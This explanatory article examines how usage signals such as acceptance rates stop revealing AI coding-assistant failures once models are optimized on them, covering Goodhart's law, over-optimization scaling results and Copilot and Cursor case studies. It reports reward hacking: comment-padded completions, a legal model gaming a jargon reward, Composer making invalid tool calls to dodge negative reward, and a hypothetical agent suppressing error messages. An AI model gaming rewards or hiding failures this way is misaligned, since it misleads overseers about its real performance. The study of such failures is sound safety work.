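# Keeping usage telemetry useful for finding failures after a model has been trained on it

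## Usage signals and what makes them diagnostic

Usage telemetry is a software product's record of what people do with it. For an AI assistant, it can show whether users accepted, edited or complained about each output, and whether they came back the next day. Developers search these records for signs of failure because paying people to check every output would cost far too much. The records are also convenient for training the model, but training on them makes them less useful for finding failures. Once developers train a model to get more acceptances, a rise in acceptances is weaker evidence that its outputs have improved.

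A programmer is using a coding assistant, a language model in her code editor that proposes the next lines in grey text. She pauses in the middle of a function that reads dates. The assistant shows four lines, and she presses tab to accept them. Half a minute later she changes one line. Ten minutes later a test fails and she deletes the other three. She types in the chat panel that the function still gets leap years wrong. The next morning she uses the assistant again.

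The log now holds six events: suggestion shown, accepted, edited, deleted, a follow-up complaint and a return visit. All but the first are usage signals, which are records of user behaviour that developers treat as hints about quality. Quality means whether the output was correct and served the user, as careful review would judge it. A reviewer would call this session a failure. The deletion and the complaint suggest failure, the acceptance and the return visit suggest success, and the edit is consistent with either. The signals also depend heavily on luck. If she had never run the test, she would not have deleted the suggestion or complained, and the log would look like that of a successful session.

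Real usage logs are sparse. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the telemetry of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Each log entry contains a timestamp, the action (shown, accepted or rejected), the code used as the prompt, and the suggestion. If the programmer keeps typing without accepting a suggestion, that counts as a rejection. The log doesn't record what the programmer reads or thinks between events.

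### Two jobs for the same signal

Developers want to use such signals for detection and for tracking, and diagnostic value means something slightly different for each. Detection means finding the individual sessions that went wrong so that somebody can look at them. Tracking means following quality over time, from week to week or from one model version to the next.

For detection, a signal's diagnostic value is how well it separates failed sessions from good ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sessions failed, and that developers flag every session in which the user deleted accepted code within ten minutes. The flag catches 60 of the 100 failures, a recall of 60 percent, and also marks 90 of the 900 good sessions, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Of the 150 flagged sessions, 40 percent are failures, so a reviewer who reads them finds failures four times as often as one who reads sessions at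 random. If the flag fired equally often in failed and good sessions, it would have no diagnostic value for detection, however many sessions it marked.

For tracking, a signal's diagnostic value is how well its trend follows the trend in quality. A signal that is mediocre at detection can still track quality, because constant errors cancel out in a comparison. The deletion flag misses 40 percent of failures, but the flagged total will still fall when failures fall, as long as the flag keeps missing the same 40 percent and false alarms hold steady. These are strong assumptions, and they can fail if different people start using the product, the interface changes, or training changes which failures users notice.

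### Acceptance as a measure of quality

The signal developers have relied on most is the acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. It is easy to collect and available immediately, and each acceptance records a decision by somebody who can read code.

The best early support came from GitHub. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed 17,420 users of the Copilot preview and matched 2,047 survey replies to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated twelve statements about their own productivity on a five-point scale, and the average was their perceived productivity score. According to the logs, the average respondent saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, of which 329 were still unchanged after 30 seconds and 241 after ten minutes.

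Acceptance rate correlated with the productivity score at 0.24, more strongly than any other measure in the study. Persistence, the share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged, correlated at only 0.06 at 30 seconds and zero at ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues had not expected this. They proposed that a suggestion which gives the programmer a template to rework may help more than a flawless but obvious line.

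The correlation of 0.24 accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation in the survey scores, which reflect the programmers' impressions of their own productivity. Nobody reviewed the code. The correlation also runs across users of a single model, so it shows that people who accept more suggestions tend to feel more productive. It doesn't show whether acceptance would rise if the model improved, which is what tracking depends on. In the same data, users in the United States had an acceptance rate of 23.5 percent at weekends and 21.2 percent in weekday working hours, mostly because different people were coding at those times. A change in the mix of users can therefore change the average even if the model stays the same.

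*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured programmers' performance directly. It gave 243 participants, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks, and hidden tests checked their solutions. One group worked unaided, while the others had autocomplete or chat from models of different strength, all long since superseded. The unaided group needed about 400 seconds per task. The larger of two CodeLlama models (an open family from Meta) cut that by 64 seconds, while the smaller one added 10. Yet programmers accepted only 5 percent of the larger model's autocomplete suggestions, against 9 percent of the smaller one's. They also rated the larger model as less helpful, and many complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code.

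The groups were small, and neither the 64-second saving nor the gap between 5 and 9 percent was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that acceptance ranks models in the wrong order. It is better evidence that acceptance follows how helpful a tool feels, which agrees with the GitHub survey. The two studies disagree about persistence. In the 2024 experiment, accepted code from the larger CodeLlama model stayed in place more often than code from the smaller one, consistent with the time savings. Mozannar and colleagues point out that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. Persistence therefore looked useless as a predictor of self-reported productivity but useful as a predictor of time saved, so a developer choosing between acceptance and persistence must first decide which of these outcomes to count as quality.

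*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions logged from 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. Its predictor estimates, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. It was right 97 percent of the time on realistic data, where most suggestions are rejected, and 92 percent on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The most important inputs were the version of the code editor, which the company said rises along with the version of the model, and the share of past suggestions that the same developer had accepted. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code did not differ meaningfully between accepted and rejected suggestions.

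These are crude descriptions of a suggestion, and none of them captures whether the code was right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive factor is probably how well the suggestion matches what the developer wanted, which no log contains at that moment. Still, if a predictor can do this well without any measure of correctness, a single acceptance must carry a good deal of information about the person and the setting. An earlier experiment by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues supports that reading. In it, 21 programmers reviewed 1,096 suggestions and labeled what they had been doing at each one. Adding those labels raised a model's accuracy in predicting acceptance from 62 to 84 percent.

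Acceptance is somewhat useful for tracking changes over time, as long as the users and interface stay the same, but it is of little use for detecting a particular failure. Companies still report it. The overview *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) lists acceptance rates of 33 percent at ZoomInfo and about 30 percent at Accenture among the main results of their trials.

### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

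The discussion so far covers signals that developers only watch. Two observations from the 1970s are about what happens when someone starts to act on an indicator.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how governments evaluate social programmes, argued that the more an indicator counts in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid for raising pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests were informative under ordinary teaching but not when pay depended on the scores. He also noted that people distrusted Chicago's voting statistics, which had elaborate safeguards, but trusted its census, which had few. He attributed this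 to the fact that jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

Speaking about monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". In the early 1970s central banks had begun to steer inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money, and each country tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures that governments had chosen as targets. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the British experience after 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". In his own account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018),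 he describes the remark as a throwaway line with only limited observation behind it. Marilyn Strathern later reworded it into the version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's law concerns a correlation that stops holding when people adjust their behaviour to a new policy, even if nobody cheats. Campbell's law concerns people with something at stake, and it covers damage to the work itself as well as to the measure. The Texarkana pupils, for example, got worse teaching as well as a misleading score. For an AI assistant, Goodhart's law applies more directly to training, where a signal can fail without anyone intending to deceive, while Campbell's fits a product team whose launch depends on a dashboard. Neither law specifies how much pressure a signal can take before it fails, and Campbell himself called his evidence mostly anecdotal.

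### How a signal becomes an optimization target

An optimization target is a signal that somebody or something pushes upward. For AI systems, the most direct push comes from reinforcement learning. A language model gives each possible output a probability and draws one, so it can be treated as a policy, a rule that assigns these probabilities in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high reward become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. If an accepted suggestion earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the average reward is the acceptance rate, which training pushes upward.

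Asking live users for every score would be slow, so developers can train a second model on old logs to predict the user's reaction, and use its prediction as the reward. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues tried a small version of this, without retraining the assistant. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every point, and used a model that predicts acceptance to find the piece most likely to be accepted. When the prompt already contained some lines of the solution, that piece lay within the first fifth of the text for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token, a single word or fragment. A short beginning is less likely to contain a mistake, so it is easier to accept, but it saves the programmer almost no work. The predictor was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may account for part of the bias. The bias toward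 short pieces did not appear when the prompt contained only the problem description.

A signal can also become a target without being used as a reward, if developers use it to choose between versions. They show two candidate models to different users and release the one with the higher acceptance rate. Each comparison may be harmless, but a long series of them favours whatever raises acceptance, including changes that don't improve quality. Ziegler and colleagues considered acceptance suitable for comparing small changes to a model but warned against making it the only criterion. Their example was an assistant that cuts each suggestion in half and offers the halves one after the other. This turns one acceptance into two and hardly increases rejections, but the user gains nothing or is slightly worse off. They also advised developers to break the figures down by programming language and user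 group, and to hold back a change that raises the overall figure but makes some group worse off.

Hand tuning is the least visible route. Engineers adjust the instructions to the model, the delay before a suggestion appears, or the confidence a suggestion must reach to be shown, and they keep the settings that improve the numbers. For example, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues designed a filter that hides suggestions the programmer would probably reject. They tested it on past Copilot sessions in which programmers had accepted 22.5 percent of suggestions. At one setting it hid 53 percent of the suggestions, 91 percent of which programmers had rejected. The researchers estimated that this would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6 percent, but expected that estimate to be too high; subtracting the hidden acceptances gives about 38 percent. Such a filter may well spare programmers some interruptions,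 but it would have raised the acceptance rate by more than half without changing the code the underlying model wrote.

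## Why training on a signal weakens its link to quality

Hiding unpromising suggestions is only one way that optimization can weaken a signal's link to quality. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy (a measure that stands in for a goal) makes it stop tracking the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The mechanisms often occur together. Some make quality fall, while others only make the signal less informative.

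### Selecting for noise

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a signal reflects something besides quality. A programmer may accept a suggestion because the code is right, but also because it looks familiar or is neatly laid out. Developers who keep the suggestions that score highest on the signal therefore also keep some that only look good.

To get an idea of the size of the effect, suppose that signal = quality + noise, where noise is everything about an output that influences users without making it better. Suppose also that quality and noise are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they are independent, their variances add, so the signal has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Its covariance with quality equals the variance of quality, which is 1. The correlation between signal and quality is therefore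 1/(1 × 1.41), or 0.71, which would be excellent for a usage signal.

If we keep only the top 1 percent of outputs by signal, their signal averages 2.67 × 1.41, or about 3.8, because the top 1 percent of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and noise contribute equally to the signal, so each averages half of that, about 1.9. This is a large improvement in quality, but selecting by quality directly would have given 2.67.

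Within the kept group, the correlation between signal and quality is about 0.30. The signals of these outputs lie close together just above the cutoff, with a variance of 0.194, down from 2. Their quality varies much more, because a signal of 3.8 can come from high quality and little noise or the reverse. At any given signal value, quality still has a variance of 0.5. On average, quality moves half as far as the signal, which adds a quarter of 0.194 and brings the total variance of quality to 0.548. The covariance is half of 0.194, or 0.097, and dividing it by √(0.194 × 0.548) = 0.326 gives the correlation.

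Developers can correct for the inflated average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theory paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to overcome, since developers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount the signal. Here the discount is one half. But discounting every output by the same factor doesn't help them tell good outputs from bad ones. The signal accounted for 50 percent of the variation in quality before selection, but it accounts for 9 percent among the kept outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

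This example is mild because it assumes a bell curve, so average quality keeps rising however hard one selects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Long tails make these outcomes more likely. If a few kinds of output attract huge numbers of acceptances for reasons unrelated to quality, hard selection will pick them out.

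### Extremal, causal and adversarial effects

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the system outside the range where the link between signal and quality was observed. Suppose an assistant usually suggests one to ten lines, and shorter suggestions within this range are more accurate and more often accepted. Training on acceptance can make suggestions shorter than those common in the logs, moving them towards the one-word suggestions that the acceptance predictor of Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues often favored. Acceptance no longer indicates useful help at that length.

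Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of the extremal problem. In one, the developers fitted too simple a rule to limited data, and its errors grow as the system moves away from those data. In the other, the relationship between the signal and quality changes beyond some point. Return visits could be an example of the second. Among people who use an assistant once or twice a week, more visits may well mean that it helps them. Somebody who comes back ten times in a day may be repeating a request that keeps failing. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

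Causal Goodhart occurs when developers intervene on the signal itself or on something that was only correlated with quality. They can raise the signal directly by splitting each suggestion in half, which produces more acceptances, or by sending reminders, which bring users back, whatever the quality of the output. Less obviously, they can change a step between quality and the signal. If good code makes programmers confident and confidence makes them accept, a reassuring label beside every suggestion raises confidence in good and bad code alike, so acceptance becomes a weaker sign of quality.

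A third causal case can weaken the signal even while quality improves. Easy tasks lead to both better suggestions and more acceptances, so task difficulty accounts for part of the correlation between quality and acceptance rate. If developers then show suggestions only on easy tasks, both averages rise, but difficulty hardly varies any more and so contributes little to the correlation. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, and their scores on two different tests are then likely to correlate less.

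Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. One variety is named after a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if an employer ranks programmers by how many suggestions they accept, they can accept everything and delete it afterwards. The agent could also be the model. A capable coding agent trained on acceptance might learn to suppress error messages, so that users keep broken code because nothing appears to be wrong. This is the worst case for failure detection because training then rewards hiding the evidence that would reveal a failure.

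### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in the OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement of how these effects grow with optimization. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two outputs a person will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model, the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model, treating its score as the true reward.

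They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero if the policies are identical. The distance in their formulas is its square root, d = √KL.

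For best-of-n, the standard formula is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 samples raises the KL from 5.9 to 10.0, but raises the distance, which is the square root of the KL, only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The gain in true reward over the original policy, R, fitted these formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

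In both formulas, α describes the initial benefit and β the damage that accumulates with distance. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the formula expands to αd − βd², whose slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β). The gain peaks there at α²/(4β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward would peak at d = 2, or about 147 samples, and return to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. The same calculation for reinforcement learning puts the peak where log d = α/β − 1.

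Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to 1,000 samples, still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The curve also helps identify the mechanism. If quality and noise are normally distributed, regressional Goodhart can waste effort but can't make true reward fall. True reward did fall, so either another mechanism must have been involved or the noise must not have been normally distributed. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, because the optimized outputs no longer resembled those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and they warned against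 extrapolating to systems capable of such effects, a warning that matters more for the far stronger models of 2026.

The experiment probably understates the problem for usage signals. The gold model both produced the labels and defined the true reward, so the experiment measured only the gap between a learned predictor and its labels. If the labels are acceptances, there is also a gap between acceptance and quality, which a better predictor of acceptance doesn't close. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can differ from what people really want and that their setup leaves this out.

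They also considered training a new proxy on fresh labels at regular intervals. If this happens k times, and α and β stay the same throughout, their reinforcement learning formula gains the term βd log k. Fresh logs would thus reduce the damage from leaving the familiar range, but not the regressional part, because new acceptances mix quality and noise just as the old ones did.

### What newer results add

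Over-optimization also occurs without a reward model, in training methods that adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting outputs to human-written answers. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

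*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much further one can optimize with more preference data. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so K should grow only as fast as log M. The researchers tested the predicted effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log M grows by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99 percent of the variation in peak reward, although log M did nearly as well.

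The comparisons in the experiment came from the gold model itself, so the law doesn't cover any difference between what users accept and quality. More logged acceptances give a better estimate of what users accept, but the result doesn't show that a company with millions of them can optimize very hard.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall (the familiar over-optimization pattern), fall and then rise, or fall steadily. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem allows a steady rise, so an imperfect proxy alone doesn't guarantee a decline.

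Their analysis also explains where the peak lies. Rank outputs by proxy score and let u be an output's percentile, from 0 to 1. The best of n random draws has the probability density n·u^(n−1). If t(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward is the integral of t(u)·n·u^(n−1). It peaks where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

∫ t(u)·(1 + n log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

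The factor 1 + n log u is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. For n = 100, the boundary is the 99th percentile, so drawing more samples shifts weight from the lower 99 percent of outputs to the top 1 percent. The true reward peaks when this shift no longer improves it. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the highest-scoring outputs, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent, a softer selection rule earned about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. Finding the right setting for that rule required true scores for a sample of outputs, because t(u) cannot be determined from the proxy scores alone.

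### A model trained to sound like a lawyer

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) includes an extreme case, a legal-reasoning experiment whose training reward did not measure correctness. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and total words. The true reward, which they logged but did not train on, was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

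Over 476 training steps, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 separate test questions fell from 50 to 7.2 percent. The model had mostly stopped answering, and the share of outputs with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 percent.

The average true reward can therefore stay nearly flat while the model's behavior changes a lot. Before training, the model answered 50 percent of the test questions correctly and 40 percent incorrectly, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered about 7 percent correctly and 4 percent incorrectly, for an average of 0.03. Both averages are close to zero, but the share of questions the model answered fell from 90 percent to about 11 percent.

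Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under such a reward, as long as answering doesn't raise the reward and not answering doesn't lower it. But their experiment doesn't establish that the model learned to avoid answering. Outputs were limited to 256 tokens, the instructions put the answer last, and the reward favoured texts longer than the limit. By the end of training, most outputs reached the limit, so the answer may have been cut off. The study used one model, one random seed and one set of reward weights.

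The result also differs from the decay of a useful signal, because the correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero during training, whereas acceptance usually carries at least some information about quality. The experiment is more useful as evidence about monitoring. Sahoo and Shenk had designed a separate score to detect outputs that merely looked lawyerly. That score depended almost entirely on length, which training on the reward increased. After training, nearly every output scored close to the maximum, and the score could no longer be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. A dashboard measure for an AI assistant would be just as unhelpful if it depended mainly on something the reward also encouraged.

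### Weights, outputs and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimize a signal: training the weights, selecting outputs, and rewriting the instructions or stored examples that a model receives. All three can exploit the same fault in the signal. If a scorer favours long answers, training can make the model wordier, selection can pick the longest candidate, and a prompt can be revised to request more detail. The methods differ in what persists and in what a reviewer can see.

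| | Training the weights | Selecting outputs | Rewriting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which candidate the user receives | Instructions, examples or stored memory |
| What persists | A new model | The scorer and the selection rule | A text reused for later requests |
| Usual limit | Computing power, data, a penalty on KL | Number of candidates | Length of the text, number of edits |
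| What a reviewer can inspect | Parameters, which are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice among them | The exact words that changed |
| Main caution | Being able to represent a behaviour doesn't mean that training will find it | More candidates expose rarer scoring errors | A small edit can change behaviour a great deal |

Wahi rejects any universal ranking of training, best-of-n and prompt rewriting by danger, even though training can change the most, and uses a toy example with five possible outputs to show why. The original policy has a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. Under a mathematical stand-in for training on this proxy, the true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Under best-of-n, it reaches 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. The stand-in for prompt rewriting has a limited range, never concentrates on the worst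 output, and finishes at 0.60.

A second proxy overrates a bad output that is already common. With this proxy, training and selection do harm from the start, and the limited range of prompt rewriting gives no protection. True reward under prompt rewriting drops to 0.04 while the proxy score is 0.87. The damage depends on which outputs the proxy misscores and whether the method can reach them. These calculations use invented numbers and no language model, so they refute a general ranking of the methods by risk but don't show which is riskier in practice.

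Wahi provides some evidence from a working system, in which a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Anyone could have read the edit, but only a separate measure of the task could show that it had not improved the system's performance.

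Many products combine prompting, selection and training. A prompt can make a flaw more common, selection can then favour the outputs that contain it, and training on the selected outputs can build it into the weights. A developer who examines only the last step may not notice where the flaw came from.

### When optimizing a signal is harmless

Training on a signal does not harm quality if, of any two policies that training can reach, the one with the higher average signal also has the higher average quality. A signal can contain errors and still meet this condition. Suppose that 10 percent of users press tab to accept every suggestion. The acceptance rate is then too high for every model, but the models remain in the right order, and training cannot raise the rate any further through those users. Wahi makes the same point about a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant.

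The condition is very strict if it must hold across all conceivable policies. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022, as Aouad and colleagues recount, that a proxy is unhackable in this sense only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, apart from trivial cases. Developers can come closer to meeting the condition by limiting the assistant's options. If they fix the length, timing and display of suggestions, and test the code before anybody sees it, training has fewer ways to raise acceptance without improving the code. Adding an option can break the condition again. For example, an assistant that can withhold suggestions can raise its acceptance rate by staying silent on hard tasks. If the reward is a prediction of acceptance, the condition has to hold for that prediction, including its errors.

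Even when training on a signal reliably improves quality, it can make the signal less useful for finding failures. In the bell-curve example, stricter selection always raises average quality, but the correlation between signal and quality falls from 0.71 to 0.30. A team may therefore be right to train on acceptance and release the better model, yet have more trouble using acceptance to find the remaining failures.

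## Finding every place where a signal is being optimized

A team can allow for this loss only if it knows which signals are being optimized, and not all of them are in the reward function. Display filters, launch decisions, and rules for dropping sessions from the training data can also push a usage signal upward. The first task is therefore to list every place where a signal affects what the model learns, what users see, or which version they get.

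Most of the documented cases come from two coding products, GitHub's Copilot and Cursor's code editor. Their developers have described their methods in some detail but have given few raw figures.

### Reward terms

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the custom model that completes code in Copilot. GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realized that focusing heavily on acceptance could favor a high volume of short, simple suggestions, which users said was not what they needed. It then began optimizing for other measures too, including accepted-and-retained characters, which counts the text that users accept and leave in place.

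After this change, splitting a suggestion in half no longer inflates the score, because it still produces two acceptances but doesn't increase the number of retained characters. Code that a user accepts and deletes a minute later no longer counts either.

However, a character count also rewards length. An early version that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning produced completions that were too long and contained too many comments. Comments are an easy way to add text because they don't affect whether the code runs. GitHub called this reward hacking and added guardrails that penalize unnecessary commentary. It doesn't say which reward term was responsible, so the character count is only a plausible cause. Whatever the cause, a team that had fixed the first problem by watching for short suggestions would have missed this one, because these completions were too long.

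GitHub reports that the new model delivers 20 percent more accepted-and-retained characters and a 12 percent higher acceptance rate. GitHub also uses both measures to help decide which models to release, so an inventory should list them as targets even if neither appears in the final reward. GitHub describes that reward in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness, and before release a separate language model scores completions on axes with the same names. GitHub doesn't say whether the two scorers share a model or instructions. If they do, a high score before release partly confirms that training worked as intended and is weaker evidence that the code is good.

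Reward terms also accumulate during training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a version of Composer, the company's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Besides the main reward for solving tasks, Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as creating a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. During training, staff noticed the model developing new habits, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal, and they occasionally added a reward to correct such behavior. Each addition can turn a measure that had revealed a problem into a target, so the inventory needs a date beside every entry.

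### Display filters

A display filter decides whether the user sees a suggestion. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and showing a suggestion every time would be distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trained the model itself to make this decision.

In the simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

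0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 0.25, so a model that maximizes it shows suggestions above that threshold and otherwise shows nothing. Developers can set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

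The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

Suppose users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. Over the same stretch of work, the new model would show 79 suggestions and users would accept 32 percent of them, or about 25. Rejections would fall from 75 to 54, which may be a real improvement because each unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer. But someone who saw only the acceptance rate could easily conclude that the model had become better at writing code. If it had shown 100 suggestions at the higher rate, users would have accepted 32.

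This outcome is unsurprising given the simplified reward, which over a day equals the number of accepted suggestions minus a quarter of the number shown. In the example, the total rises from 0 to about 5.5, and 5.25 of that comes from showing fewer suggestions. We can't tell from the published figures whether the model kept the same accepted suggestions or lost some useful ones and gained others. The figures also don't include how much code each accepted suggestion contained.

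A filter can be hard to find in the code. Jain says that in 2022 a programmer, Parth Thakkar, discovered one in Copilot that computed a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the score was below 15 percent. Jain's best guess is that the score predicted acceptance. Because that filter was separate from the language model, someone inspecting only the model's training would have missed it. Cursor's later filter is part of the model's weights, so someone looking for a separate component would not find it.

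Acceptance often enters a filter as a substitute for something harder to measure. In their study of when to show suggestions, Mozannar and colleagues began with the programmer's time. Let V be the time needed to check a suggestion, W the time needed to write the code by hand, and E the time needed to edit an accepted suggestion. Ignoring any delay before the suggestion appears, showing it takes V + pE + (1 − p)W on average, and hiding it takes W. Showing it therefore saves time only if:

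p > V/(W − E)

If checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 30 and editing an accepted suggestion takes 10, then accepting saves 20 seconds. Showing the suggestion therefore saves time on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 5/20, or 25 percent. For a longer piece of code that would save 100 seconds once accepted, the threshold is 5 percent. A fixed cutoff of 25 percent would hide that longer suggestion if its chance of acceptance were 10 percent, although showing it would save 5 seconds on average.

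The researchers couldn't estimate these times well. Their best predictor explained only 13 percent of the variation in checking time and was not much better than always guessing the median, so they built the filter on predicted acceptance alone. They acknowledged that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, for instance by giving the programmer an idea, and that a filter trained on too little data could hide helpful code. They tested the filter by replaying old logs, so they couldn't tell whether it made programmers more productive.

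Using acceptance to choose which suggestion to show can also lower quality, as the offline test with shortened solutions suggested. Suppose each line of a seven-line solution has an independent 90 percent chance of being right. The whole solution is then right only 48 percent of the time, so a system that displays the candidate most likely to be accepted will tend to offer just the first line. Cursor's allowance for suggestion size may counter this bias, but it brings back the risk of rewarding length.

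### Rules for discarding data

Training pipelines often discard some examples, and the rule for discarding them can look like routine cleaning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports a case where such a rule changed the model's behavior. Cursor releases a version of Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. The cycle can take as little as five hours.

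Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. If Composer solves a task 20 percent of the time, its attempts earn an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A simple form of reinforcement learning then makes those attempted solutions less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so other outputs must become more likely. Broken calls are discarded, which in effect gives them a reward of 0, so they become more likely on any task with a success rate below 50 percent.

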